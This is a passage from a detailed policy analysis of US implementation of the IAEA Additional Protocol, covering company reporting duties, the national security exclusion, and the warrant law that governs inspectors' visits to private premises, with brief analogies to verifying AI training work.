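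The main text of the Regulations gives the wrong form number for the one-page no changes report. It lists Form AP-16, which in the handbook is a continuation sheet, instead of AP-17. The table of deadlines that BIS issued with the Regulations in 2008 has the right number, but the main text is still uncorrected eighteen years later. The error is trivial, but it suggests that BIS rarely revisits the Regulations.

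The American declaration to the IAEA is due by 15 May, which gives BIS just under fifteen weeks after the companies' deadline to compile the reports and have other agencies clear them. The declaration due by 15 May 2026 would include both a factory that opened on 2 January 2025, more than sixteen months earlier, and one that opened on 31 December 2025, less than five months earlier.

Delays of this length matter little for a tube factory that may run for decades, but a large AI training run could be over before anyone reported it. The nuclear forms do include one report that is due before the activity starts. Under the NRC's rules, a company that plans to process certain waste no longer under safeguards must report at least 210 days in advance.

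### Corrections

A company has 30 days to send an *amended report* to correct an error or omission in its latest report, or to report a change of owner, address or contact person. Minor typing errors can wait until the next annual update. The American government does not share changes of owner or contact person outside the government, but needs them to know whom to call about a visit.

A corrected production figure may not reach the IAEA for some time either. In a December 2021 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it generally could not process amended reports in time for the declaration, because other agencies have to clear every entry and do this once a year. BIS also found it impractical to send corrections to the IAEA separately afterwards. If the tube maker notices in March that it has reported a tenth of its true output, the 30-day deadline means BIS will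 know by April, but the wrong figure could stay in the IAEA's records until the next year's declaration.

### Questions from the IAEA

When the IAEA asks about an entry that came from a company's report, BIS writes to the company, which has 15 calendar days to send a *supplemental information report* on Form AP-15. The IAEA might ask, for example, why the tube maker's output has doubled in a year. The company may also have to describe other activities in the same building if they are relevant to the question. The Regulations allow this procedure only after a specific IAEA request, so BIS cannot use it for its own questions.

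An American company that imports listed nuclear equipment has to report the purchase only if the IAEA asks the United States to confirm the delivery. BIS then writes to the company, which has 30 calendar days to reply on Form AP-14. The company may never have dealt with BIS before, since this duty applies even to those without a reportable factory, mine or research project.

Companies need to take these deadlines from the Regulations, because the handbook counts the same periods in working days in one passage and in calendar days in its table of deadlines. A company that relied on the working-day passage could answer an IAEA question about a week late.

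### Records and compliance reviews

A company must keep the documents it used to prepare a report until three years after the report was due or filed, whichever is later. If the tube maker filed its report for 2025 on 20 January 2026, before the due date of 31 January, it must keep the papers until 31 January 2029. If it filed late, on 10 March, it must keep them until 10 March 2029. A company that buys a plant during the year and reports for the whole year must obtain the seller's records.

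These papers are useful in a *compliance review*, in which BIS asks a company for information to check that it is following the reporting and record-keeping rules. If the company needs more than the usual 30 days to reply, it can request one extension before the deadline, and BIS may grant up to 30 more days. A company that cannot supply the information must fully explain why, and one that ignores the request risks an investigation.

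Reviews of this kind are better at finding errors than omissions. BIS can check a reported production figure against the factory's records. But the duty to keep records applies to documents that support a required report or letter, and a laboratory that has never reported anything has no such documents.

### The online system that BIS proposed in 2021

On 29 December 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to replace paper reports with an online service, the Additional Protocol Reporting System. Companies were still sending forms by fax, post, courier or hand, and BIS officials processed them manually. BIS expected the service to save companies time and reduce errors, partly because they could copy entries from one report to the next. Each company would appoint an administrator to open an account and decide which colleagues could file. Companies that report under BIS's rules,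 including small businesses, would have to use the service, while those that report under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules could choose to.

BIS also proposed abolishing amended reports and having companies send changes on the form for supplemental information, still within 30 days. This would have simplified the paperwork, but the IAEA would not have received corrections any sooner, because the agencies would still have cleared the declaration only once a year.

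The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted public comments on the proposal until 14 February 2022, but had not adopted it by 7 August 2026. The eCFR text of that date still has the passages about first reports due in December 2008, which the proposal would have deleted, and does not require online filing. CustomsMobile's *Where to submit reports*, a copy of the filing rule from April 2025, lists the same methods as in 2008: fax, hand delivery, courier and post. BIS's web page for reporting companies, *U.S. Additional Protocol*, gives a postal address in Washington for completed forms.

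The handbook's form for mines, Form AP-6, nevertheless already uses terms from the proposal. BIS wanted to drop the term "suspended" and call an idle mine "closed-down" until its owner removed the essential equipment, and "decommissioned" after that. The Regulations keep the old terms, so an idle mine that could reopen is "suspended" under the Regulations and "closed-down" on the form. The Regulations require only one report from a closed-down mine, so an owner who ticked "closed-down" for an idle mine and then read the Regulations might stop reporting, even though the duty continues for as long as the mine could run.

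## The national security exclusion

After companies report, federal officials decide how much of the information to give the IAEA. The national security exclusion in Article 1 of the Additional Protocol lets them omit an entry from the declaration and later refuse or limit a visit. Richard Lugar told the U.S. Senate in 2004 that the provision was crucial to American acceptance of the protocol.

### The wording of Articles 1.b and 1.c

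Article 1.b, as the NRC quotes it, requires the United States to apply the protocol, "excluding only instances" in which doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" or to places and information associated with them. Article 1.c adds a right to use managed access to protect those activities, places and information. This right is "without prejudice" to Article 1.b, so officials who allow a restricted visit do not give up the right to refuse one.

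The wording of this exception is narrow. "Excluding only" implies that the protocol applies everywhere else, and "direct" suggests that a loose connection with defence is not enough. But Article 1.b does not define "direct" or "national security significance", or specify who decides whether an activity qualifies. Some treaties explicitly leave that judgement to the country concerned. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for instance, permits security measures that a member "considers necessary". Article 1.b has no such phrase, so the IAEA could in theory argue that it may at least question an American claim that an activity is excluded.

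The United States rejected that reading well before the protocol took effect. On 30 April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to Mohamed ElBaradei that these decisions were "a unilateral prerogative of the United States" and that it did not have to justify them to anyone else. He added that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, which printed the letter, noted that the IAEA had not answered it. The committee's staff asked IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna and found no sign of a negative reaction. The Senate then consented on the understanding that the government would follow the letter, and Congress repeated this understanding in the Act. The IAEA's silence does not mean it agreed, but it would now find it hard to contest an exclusion after the United States had announced its terms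 so clearly.

### Who decides, and by what test

The department whose interests are at stake decides alone whether to apply the exclusion, and it may not be the department that collected the report. Linton Brooks, who headed the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption" and did not exist to spare people the trouble of filling in forms.

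Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the government has not published its main test, a set of principles for applying the exclusion. It drew up the principles in February 1998, more than three months before it signed the protocol. A Department of Defense (2008) instruction to its staff lists them among its references. The Senate committee saw them only in a classified study.

The best public guide to the exclusion is the Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), the instruction that replaced the 2008 one. It defines activities of direct national security significance as any current or former activity of the department associated with "military, national security, or homeland defense capability or intent". Its open-ended list of examples includes training, supply, research and infrastructure. Protected places include those the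 department once owned, leased, funded or merely used. A warehouse where the Army kept spare parts in the 1990s seems to fit. The word "direct" narrows the definition very little, though officials still have to judge whether the IAEA could gain access to such a place.

### Managed access, classification and business confidentiality

Several other rules also protect sensitive information, and they have different effects.

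| Protection | What it covers | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security exclusion, Article 1.b | Activities of direct national security significance, with associated places and information | The United States government | The IAEA receives no entry, makes no visit or may not use a particular technique |
| Managed access, Article 1.c | The same | The United States government | The visit goes ahead with restrictions |
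| Managed access, Article 7 | Trade secrets, safety, physical protection, and information that could help someone build a weapon | Any country with an additional protocol | The visit goes ahead with restrictions |
| Classification | Information that the government has formally made secret | Officials with authority to classify | The IAEA may not receive the information |
| Business confidentiality | A company's commercial information | Companies, through the government | The IAEA may receive the information but must not disclose it |

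The exclusion is wider than classification because it also covers places, activities and unclassified information. The government can leave a factory out of the declaration because an inspector might see something sensitive there, even if the factory's address is public. The Act separately forbids officials from giving the IAEA classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category that includes nuclear weapon designs.

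Business confidentiality is a weaker ground for withholding information than national security. The tube maker's production figure may be a trade secret, but the government still sends it to the IAEA, which must protect it. A Commerce Department official told the Senate committee that the protocol gave the United States no more right to protect its companies' secrets than any other country had. If the United States had claimed more, it would have undermined its promise that American industry would bear the same burdens as industry elsewhere.

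### Removing an entry from the declaration

Suppose the tube maker's factory is next to a workshop with a Navy contract. The tube maker reports to BIS by 31 January, and BIS shares the draft entry with other agencies. The Department of Defense's nuclear treaty manager sends it to the armed services and defence agencies, which have 60 calendar days to approve it or mark it for exclusion. The manager then sends the combined list of exclusions to the Commerce Department. If agencies disagree about an entry, they resolve the disagreement under NSPD-57, the 2008 presidential directive.

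Under the instruction, reviewers exclude a place when in doubt, and if they lack essential information about it, they leave it out until the information arrives. The exclusion also covers a place whose proximity to a defence location could give the IAEA access to that location. Reviewers could therefore remove the tube maker's entry because of the workshop next door, even though the tubes are for power stations. The IAEA would not see the entry or any notice that something was missing.

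The Energy Department has a similar policy. Brooks testified that it would not declare any activity that it could not let inspectors visit. Security staff at each laboratory check the draft entries, followed by headquarters and then the Defense Department. Brill's letter applied the same principle to the whole American declaration, which would include only unclassified activities to which the United States could give the IAEA enough access to verify the entry.

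This principle makes the government less likely to turn inspectors away, but it also keeps harmless facts out of the declaration. For example, the government would omit an entry stating that a laboratory studies fuel pellets if the pellets were in a building that foreign visitors could not enter, even if the entry itself revealed nothing of military value.

The Defense Department can also have an entry removed after the IAEA has received it, for example because of a new contract or a new threat. The removal can last for a fixed period or indefinitely. In this case the IAEA can see that a location is missing by comparing the new declaration with the old one, but it has no right to know why.

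### Companies can ask for an exclusion but cannot invoke it

The Department of Defense defines the exclusion as a right of the lead agencies with national security interests at stake. The lead agencies are the Departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and State, the CIA and the NRC. A company therefore cannot invoke the exclusion itself. It also cannot skip its report because it expects the government to remove the entry. The exclusion limits what the United States gives the IAEA, and a company that withholds information from the United States can still be penalized under the Act.

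Defence contractors have a regular way to raise the question of an exclusion. Defense Department contracts for research and development and for major weapons programmes include a clause requiring contractors to notify the department if they have to report any activities under the protocol. According to a copy of the contracting rules on OMB.report, the programme manager must then either assess whether and how the IAEA could have access or justify an exclusion in writing. A company without such a contract would have to persuade BIS or the NRC that an agency had an interest to protect.

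### Refusing or limiting a visit

If the IAEA asks to visit a declared place, Defense Department staff first consider managed access, which includes measures such as covering equipment. They use the exclusion only if such measures would not be enough. They can apply the exclusion to only part of a visit, for example by letting inspectors look around a workshop but not take samples.

Defense Department officials on the team that accompanies the inspectors can withhold their agreement to an activity and refer the dispute to their superiors. If the dispute is still unresolved at the protocol's deadline, the officials must apply the exclusion until it is resolved. Because notice can be as short as 24 hours, this default could easily decide the outcome.

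The power to refuse inspectors access is unusual among arms control agreements. Susan Burk, then the acting Assistant Secretary of State for Nonproliferation, contrasted it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects secrets by restricting what inspectors do. Under the Additional Protocol, the United States can also keep inspectors out.

### The safeguards Congress added

The protocol allows the U.S. government to make national security exclusions, and Congress made some of them mandatory. The Act forbids the government to declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department location of direct national security significance, or to open it to inspection. Even the President could not lawfully declare a weapons laboratory as a show of goodwill. The Act doesn't define "direct national security significance" either, so the agencies still largely decide which locations the ban covers.

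Congress also required the President to give it 60 days' notice before adding places to the declaration or removing them. The President must give reasons for each change and certify that every agency with a security interest in a listed place has examined it, and that measures exist to protect secrets there during an inspection. Under the Senate's 2004 resolution, Congress can block an addition during the 60 days by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto the joint resolution.

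The notice period leaves very little time for review. If Congress must have the list 60 days before the declaration goes to Vienna on 15 May, the agencies have to finish by 16 March, only 44 days after the companies' deadline. The Defense Department's reviewers therefore cannot take their full 60 days to review a new factory that reports on the last day. In 2004, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations chose not to require 60 days' advance notice of additions because the declaration might not be ready until shortly before it was due, but Congress put the requirement into the Act two years later.

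The Act contains several precautions for inspections:

- The President must have officials assess, at least every five years, whether inspectors could learn anything of direct national security significance at the places open to them.
- Government personnel must accompany inspectors at all times.
- Nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism may not serve as inspectors there.

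The United States can also reject individual inspectors, and it rejected about ten in the decade up to 2004. The Senate made the first round of assessments one of its conditions for ratification.

Nearly all these measures guard against telling the IAEA too much. Congress receives an explanation when the President removes a declared place, but the Act does not require a list of the places that agencies excluded from the start. If a department used the exclusion just to avoid trouble, the notices to Congress would probably not reveal it.

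### Environmental samples

Brill's letter ruled out sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site, because particles in a wall swab or soil sample can reveal what nuclear work has gone on nearby. Officials can cover a machine or lock away a document, but they can't be sure what the particles in a sample will show. In 1992, IAEA samples exposed significant omissions in North Korea's account of its plutonium production.

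The Act goes much further. It covers both sampling at a particular location and wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect samples at many points across a region. The IAEA's Board of Governors had not approved the wide-area method when the Senate considered the protocol. The government must refuse either kind unless the President determines, and reports to Congress, that three conditions hold:

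- The sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state.
- It will not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance.
- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA, or has itself asked for the sampling.

The U.S. Congress added that neither "setting a good example of cooperation" nor building political support for sampling in other countries makes sampling necessary. This is striking because the Act's own findings justify the protocol by the encouragement it may give other countries. Congress was willing to have companies fill in forms and receive visitors to set an example, but it wanted a technical reason for taking samples.

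An IAEA request to test a new sampling method at an American laboratory before using it in Iran might meet the first condition. A request to swab the tube maker's floor to settle a question about the American declaration apparently would not, even if the factory had no connection with defence, because the result would provide no information about a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Congress presented these limits as applying Article 1.b, but that article permits exclusion only to protect activities of direct national security significance. The first condition has nothing to do with secrets, so it is hard to reconcile with that wording. A dispute is unlikely because the IAEA has little reason to ask for samples in the United States.

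### A fuel plant that also supplies the Navy

A privately owned plant that makes fuel for power stations in one building and fuel for submarines in another may still be open to IAEA inspection, even though submarine fuel contains highly enriched uranium and its design is secret. BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, makes naval reactor components, and the IAEA had inspected it by 2004 because it held or processed nuclear material that the military no longer needed.

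The Act's ban on declaring sensitive locations applies to those of the Defense and Energy Departments, which may not include a private plant. But another clause bars declaring sensitive information about any location associated with those departments' activities, so the government would certainly leave out details of the submarine fuel.

The civil building is harder to judge. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations gave a nearly identical case, unclassified civil work at an installation that also does national security work, as an example of when to use managed access under Article 1.c. The protocol also lets the United States define the boundary of a nuclear site, so officials might be able to treat the civil building separately. They could then declare it, bring inspectors in by a route that avoids the naval work, and forbid sampling because stray particles might reveal the enrichment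 of the Navy's fuel.

This would work only if the two operations were reasonably separate. If they shared a laboratory that tested both kinds of fuel, the Defense Department might decide that covering things up would not be enough, and exclude the laboratory or even the whole plant. The owner would then avoid visits that a German competitor has to accept, even though half of the owner's business was the same as the competitor's.

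### A university laboratory with a defence contract

Suppose a university has two projects in one laboratory. A donor pays for the first, the study described earlier of laser enrichment with a surrogate element. The Army pays for the second, which concerns high-powered lasers and has nothing to do with nuclear fuel. Only the enrichment study is reportable. The university sends Form AP-4 to BIS and, if the Army contract contains the notification clause, also informs the Defense Department.

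The programme manager must then decide whether inspectors could visit the enrichment experiment without learning about the Army's lasers. If covering the Army's equipment would be enough, the entry can go into the declaration. Otherwise, the manager can seek an exclusion. The department's definitions would support an exclusion because the Army funds the work and the definitions protect unclassified information too. After the Army contract ended, the definitions would still apply to the work as a former activity.

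The university might prefer to appear in the declaration, perhaps because it values openness or has foreign partners, but it doesn't get to decide. It could offer to move the donor's project to another building, which would weaken the case for exclusion. Otherwise, because of an unrelated laser in the same room, the IAEA might not receive a report of the enrichment research, one of the few kinds of private research that the protocol covers.

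### The other nuclear-weapon states

The other four nuclear-weapon states also have additional protocols, but they accepted less of the model text. Brooks told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 2004 that only the United States had accepted all of it. The Chinese and Russian protocols deal mainly with nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states. France and the United Kingdom accepted more, but they too concentrated on information that would help the IAEA detect undeclared work in those states. The British protocol, for example, allows wide-area sampling only to find covert activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state, much like the condition Congress later imposed by statute in the United States. A country that promises to declare less has less need for a broad exclusion. The United States promised to declare nearly everything but kept the right to exclude items, which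 set a better example but left the IAEA less certain what it would receive.

### Can a declaration be credible if the government decides what to omit?

The main objection to the exclusion is that it prevents the IAEA from verifying whether the American declaration is complete. If a workshop that makes centrifuge parts is missing from the declaration, its owner may have failed to report it, BIS may have overlooked it, or the Defense Department may have excluded it. The IAEA cannot tell which of these happened, and the United States does not have to explain the omission.

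In his letter, Brill told the IAEA to judge completeness only by the information on civil activities, but warned that the United States might also exclude some activities at civil locations. Burk acknowledged in her testimony that "completeness" applied only to what the United States needed to report. The IAEA can still look for contradictions within the declaration, or compare American trade reports with those of other countries. These checks may catch errors in what was declared, but they are a poor way to find omissions.

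The executive branch accepted this point but denied that it mattered. It told the committee in a written answer that verifying completeness was "not the purpose of Protocol implementation in nuclear weapons states". Neither the voluntary offer nor the Additional Protocol was meant to verify that the United States was giving up its weapons. Arms Control Today reported that Burk told the senators inspections still had value because they served a "political purpose".

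This reply is convincing about weapons but weaker on commercial fairness, which was the reason for the American offer in 1967. Foreign companies can believe that their American rivals carry the same burden only if the government rarely excludes ordinary civil work. They cannot check this, because the principles for exclusion are secret and the IAEA has no record of entries that officials remove before the first declaration. The reply also holds only if nobody needs the declaration as evidence, so it would not help a government that wanted to use declarations to check on a rival's AI projects.

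## International inspectors on private premises

The IAEA can ask questions about what the American declaration contains, though it cannot see what US officials removed. If the answers don't satisfy it, it can ask to visit. These visits, known as complementary access, bring foreign inspectors onto the premises of companies that never signed the Additional Protocol. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects those companies against unreasonable searches, so the government can't simply order them to admit the inspectors.

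### What leads to a visit

Complementary access is not routine, so a company could report every January for decades without a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the preamble to the Regulations that the IAEA analyses the declaration before deciding whether to request access.

*Complementary Access* (eCFR, 2008), the part of the Regulations that governs visits, allows inspectors to check a mine or ore beneficiation plant for undeclared activity even if the owner's report has no errors. They may visit a factory or laboratory only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it.

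Suppose the tube maker reported making 10 metric tons of zirconium tubes last year, but a foreign government tells the IAEA that a power company in its country received 30 metric tons from the factory. The IAEA would normally have to raise the discrepancy with the United States first. BIS would pass the question to the tube maker, which would have 15 calendar days to answer. If the tube maker explained that the other 20 tons came from stock and the IAEA accepted this, inspectors would not visit the factory.

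The protocol lets the IAEA skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. But in a 2002 letter to the IAEA, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed in its report, Kenneth Brill wrote that the United States foresaw no circumstances in which the agency would need to do so. He also wrote that he expected the IAEA to use American visits to improve its work in non-nuclear-weapon states. The rule for factories makes this harder, because a real discrepancy in the tube maker's figures may teach inspectors nothing useful about other countries, and the ideal factory for trying out a new technique may have filed a perfect report. Under the protocol, the United States can get around this by inviting the IAEA to a location that the agency has no other reason to visit.

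The IAEA has much less access to places that are missing from the declaration. The protocol lets it name such a place only to take environmental samples there, and the President must first approve the sampling under strict conditions that Congress set. The Regulations allow other visits to undeclared places only if the American government agrees. So an inspector who suspected that an unreported workshop was making centrifuge parts could not insist on seeing it.

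### One visit, hour by hour

Suppose the tube maker's explanation does not persuade the IAEA, and it sends the American government a written request for access, which arrives at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday. The protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice, so the inspectors could arrive at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The 24 hours start when the government receives the request, so the company has only the time that remains after BIS contacts it.

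BIS faxes the company a written notice at 11 a.m. The notice gives the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing the factory, the planned activities, the expected start and length, and the inspectors' names and titles. If BIS can't deliver it to anyone in charge, it may post the notice prominently at the factory.

The company has four hours, until 3 p.m., to tell BIS whether it consents and whether it wants help from an advance team. The owner, the operator, the occupant or the agent in charge may consent, so a plant manager could consent before the company's lawyers have read the fax. If BIS has not received consent by then, it will seek a warrant. It has 18 hours left to get one, most of them outside normal court hours.

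An advance team costs the company nothing and helps it make practical arrangements and work out what it needs to protect. But BIS may not be able to send one on 24 hours' notice. The tube maker's staff might then have to spend Tuesday evening deciding on their own which papers to lock away and which machines to cover.

On Wednesday at 9 a.m. the inspectors arrive with a *host team* led by BIS, which stays with them throughout. Both groups show their credentials. The company then gives a briefing of up to an hour on its safety, health, environmental and security rules. The company can also describe the factory, correct its earlier reports and propose a plan for the visit, which lets it suggest a route before the inspectors ask for one.

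From 10 a.m. the inspectors can look at the areas that the host team's leader has agreed to after consulting the company. They may use radiation detectors, but the company must also show them the documents behind its report, which are likely to be more useful in a dispute over tonnage. A previous owner who still holds some of these documents must make them available to the host team. The Regulations set no maximum length for a visit. The host team tries to keep it within business hours, but it can run into the evening.

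The inspectors may communicate freely with IAEA headquarters in Vienna during the visit, but they may not remove or transmit a document, photograph or sample from the factory without the host team's consent.

Within 60 days of a visit, the IAEA must tell the United States what the inspectors did. It must report any findings within 30 days of reaching them. BIS gives the company the results as far as practicable and sends a letter about anything that needs follow-up. If the IAEA wants more information after the visit, the company has 30 days from BIS's written request to supply it in an amended report. The President must also tell Congress when the IAEA notifies the United States of its activities and conclusions.

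### Why a company may refuse consent but not obstruct a visit

Two neighbouring sections of the Act, published in the U.S. Congress's *United States and India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006), seem to contradict each other. The first lets an owner withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", but the second makes it an offence to wilfully refuse an authorised visit.

Refusing entry is an offence only if the visit is authorised. The government needs consent or a warrant to enter, except for some visits to nuclear sites at very short notice. If the tube maker refuses before a judge has signed a warrant, it commits no offence, because the government cannot yet enforce its request. If the company locks its gates after the warrant is signed, it is obstructing an authorised visit and risks the Act's civil and criminal penalties. The Act does not address a company that consents and then changes its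 mind during the visit. The safest course for the government would be to stop and get a warrant.

Congress had little choice about allowing refusals because of two Supreme Court decisions from 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco apartment manager had told housing inspectors that a tenant named Camara was living in a ground-floor unit in breach of the building's occupancy permit. Camara refused three times to let them in without a warrant, and the city charged him with refusing a lawful inspection (Hersey and Ventura, *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, 1998). The Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, it applied the rule to the parts of business premises closed to the public.

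### The two grounds for a warrant

*Camara* gave owners the right to demand a warrant, but it also made the warrant easier to get. The police normally have to show a judge *probable cause*, meaning evidence that they are reasonably likely to find signs of a crime in a particular place. The Court accepted that a city could not enforce its housing code this way, because many defects are invisible from the street. It allowed inspectors to get an *administrative warrant* without grounds to suspect a particular building, as long as they chose buildings by reasonable standards. These standards keep officials from singling people out arbitrarily.

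*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the same reasoning to workplace safety inspections. A federal inspector tried to enter an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant, and the owner turned him away. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but said the government could get a warrant by showing that it had specific evidence of a violation or that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

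The nuclear Act follows *Barlow's* closely. The government must give the judge an affidavit, a sworn statement, that it selected the location for one of two reasons:

- There is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that information the company had to report is incorrect or incomplete, and that the location contains evidence of this.
- The location was selected under a reasonable general administrative plan based on specific neutral criteria.

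The affidavit must also list the items, documents and areas to be searched, and give assurances that the inspectors will stay within the protocol's limits. The judge normally hears only the government's side.

The Act tells the judge to issue a warrant promptly on an affidavit "stating" these things. The equivalent law for chemical plants, *22 USC 6725*, requires an affidavit "showing" them. A judge who took the nuclear wording literally might issue a warrant just because an official had sworn that probable cause existed. That would probably be a mistake, since the Fourth Amendment leaves it to the judge to decide whether there is probable cause. The Act also requires the government to give the judge all appropriate information about why it wants access to this location.

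Mines fit the second ground fairly well. The IAEA needs no suspicion to visit them, so the government could show, for example, that the mine was chosen at random from all operating mines. The chemical weapons inspectorate already chooses some types of plant by weighted random selection.

Factories are more difficult because a visit has to start from a question about a particular entry in the declaration, which makes it hard to present as part of a general plan. To get a warrant, the government would probably need specific evidence that the company's report was wrong. The gap between 10 tons reported and 30 tons delivered might be enough, especially if the company had no record of the stock it claimed to have sold. If the tube maker's output had only doubled in a year, the IAEA could reasonably ask why, but growth is not evidence of a false report. The IAEA could then have a valid reason under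 the protocol to request a visit while the government had no ground for a warrant.

BIS could try to close this gap by adopting a rule to seek access whenever a written answer leaves a question open. The rule would treat all companies alike. But the IAEA would still decide which answers to accept, and a judge might think this left inspectors with too much discretion.

If the judge refused a warrant, the United States would not necessarily break its promise to the IAEA. For factories and laboratories, a government that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. BIS could, for example, offer more documents or seek access to an adjacent location. The protocol has no such alternative for mines, but warrants for mines should be easier to obtain.

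### A request based on intelligence

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells the IAEA that the tube maker is secretly producing centrifuge rotor tubes in a back room, but will not say how it knows. A request to inspect the company could not rest on a neutral plan, because the tip singled it out, so the government would have to show probable cause.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the circumstances when they assess a tip, including how truthful the informant is and how the informant learned the facts. Hersey and Ventura applied this test to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect place in another member's territory. The accusing country must describe its concern, but it does not have to supply evidence or identify its source. Hersey and Ventura concluded that the American government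 probably could not get a criminal warrant on such information, because the judge could not tell whether the source was reliable. The request might also be too vague about which rooms to search and what to look for.

They did not think administrative warrants would solve the problem, because the convention allowed challenge inspections almost anywhere, including homes and businesses that had nothing to do with chemicals and where people had every reason to expect privacy.

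The government had already conceded part of this argument. In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a Department of Justice statement to a Senate subcommittee, Richard Shiffrin argued that administrative warrants would be enough for declared chemical plants, because their owners worked in a heavily regulated industry and knew that inspectors might come. But for an undeclared place, the government might need a criminal warrant, and sometimes it would lack the evidence to get one, so the inspection could not go ahead. Shiffrin pointed out that the United States would still be complying with the convention, which allows a country to take account of its constitutional limits on searches.

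Congress later required a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses, but the nuclear Act provides only for administrative warrants, even where the government relies on probable cause. A company could object that a visit prompted by a tip requires a criminal warrant. The Supreme Court accepted a lower standard in *Camara* partly because housing inspectors were not looking for evidence of a crime, whereas wilfully failing to report the making of rotor tubes is a crime. The government could reply that the IAEA wants an accurate declaration and cannot prosecute anyone. That is a fair answer for an ordinary discrepancy, but it is less convincing if American officials already suspect the owner of hiding something and plan to use what the inspectors find.

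In other respects, it should be easier to get a warrant based on a nuclear tip than on a chemical accusation. The IAEA must give its reasons for a visit in writing, and it normally asks for an explanation first, so American officials have time to investigate. They can also show the judge secret evidence without the company seeing it. If they found that the tube maker had bought machines suited to making rotor tubes, this could support the tip and establish probable cause. An unexplained assertion that some country "has information" should not be enough for a warrant.

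So the Fourth Amendment allows visits based on intelligence, but makes them depend on evidence that someone is willing to show an American judge. Koplow, in *Arms Control Inspection*, similarly concluded that some inspections under agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union would need a warrant and others could not take place at all. He wanted future negotiators to design their inspections with this in mind. For AI, this would favour using a neutral method to choose which declared data centres to inspect, rather than relying on a right to search places that a rival government suspects.

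### Two hours' notice at nuclear sites

When inspectors are already at a nuclear site, notice can be as short as two hours, or less in exceptional cases. The government would have little chance of getting a warrant in that time, so the Act lets it enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent the Fourth Amendment allows.

Congress did not spell out how far that is. The government's best argument probably comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld the warrantless inspection of a vehicle dismantler's yard. The Department of Justice cited the case for the principle that owners in closely regulated industries can expect much less privacy. Nuclear power plants are among the most closely regulated businesses in America. The argument would be weaker if the building belonged to an unrelated company that rented space on the site. The tube maker's factory is not on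 a nuclear site, so it is entitled to the normal procedure.

### What a company can protect

Consent does not give inspectors the run of the factory. The Act generally excludes several kinds of information from a visit:

- financial data, except production data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- prices
- personnel records
- patent data
- records kept to comply with environmental or workplace-safety rules
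- research data

The inspectors could therefore check how many tons of tubes left the factory, but they would not normally learn what the customer paid. Under the Act, the exclusions do not cover anything that the protocol requires. Under the Regulations, the leader of the host team decides when inspectors need to see an excluded record, after hearing from the company and consulting the rest of the team, and the company cannot veto the decision. Research data that a laboratory has reported on Form AP-3 or AP-4 is not excluded.

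The Act also bars some American officials from the visit. BIS can invite other agencies to join the host team, but not employees of the Environmental Protection Agency or of the Labor Department's mine and workplace safety agencies. Without this ban, a company that let inspectors in to help the government keep an international promise might be fined for an unrelated violation, such as a blocked fire exit. The ban covers only taking part in the visit, so nothing in the Act stops a BIS official from telling a safety agency about a serious hazard afterwards.

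Military technology has separate protection. If the tube maker also makes missile parts, the inspectors are not allowed access, without government authorisation, to technology controlled by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for defence goods. The company must identify this technology to the host team as soon as practicable after BIS notifies it of the visit. This could be the most urgent job on Tuesday afternoon, because the host team may not recognise a controlled drawing on an engineer's desk.

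Managed access protects sensitive equipment and information in places that inspectors need to enter. Under an arrangement between the United States and the IAEA, the host team may cover equipment, remove papers, have computers logged off, and limit instruments and environmental sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, the team may let only individual inspectors into certain areas.

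At the tube factory, staff might cover a machine whose design is secret and give the inspectors a production log with the customers' names removed. If these limits kept the inspectors from settling the question about tonnage, the host team would have to make every reasonable effort to find another way, such as letting them count the finished tubes in the warehouse.

The only organisation that commented on the draft regulations in 2008 worried that these protections were too vague, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not defined confidential business information or said who would decide what counted. It wanted the operator of a location to be able to identify this information. BIS replied that the owner or operator was responsible for this decision "in the first instance". It said the company could give its views through the advance team, the limits on records, the consultation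 about which areas inspectors may see, and managed access.

The commenter also feared that companies might lose secrets because the draft did not explain how managed access would work. BIS answered that the measures would vary with the circumstances and that it would work out a plan with those in charge of each location. Companies under BIS rules do not have to prepare a plan before they hear of a visit, unlike facilities that the IAEA has selected for regular safeguards. BIS advised the commenter to ask the NRC for guidance because the commenter's site was under the NRC.

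BIS had a good reason not to write a definition, since trade secrets at a tube factory are very different from those at a university laser laboratory. But its approach leaves the final decision to the host team's leader, after the company has said what it considers sensitive. It also leaves most of the planning to the day before the inspectors arrive, when an advance team may be unavailable. A company with a lot to lose can plan earlier by asking the government to negotiate a *location-specific subsidiary arrangement* with the IAEA. This arrangement sets out in advance how visits to the company's premises will work, and the host team must follow it when applying managed access.

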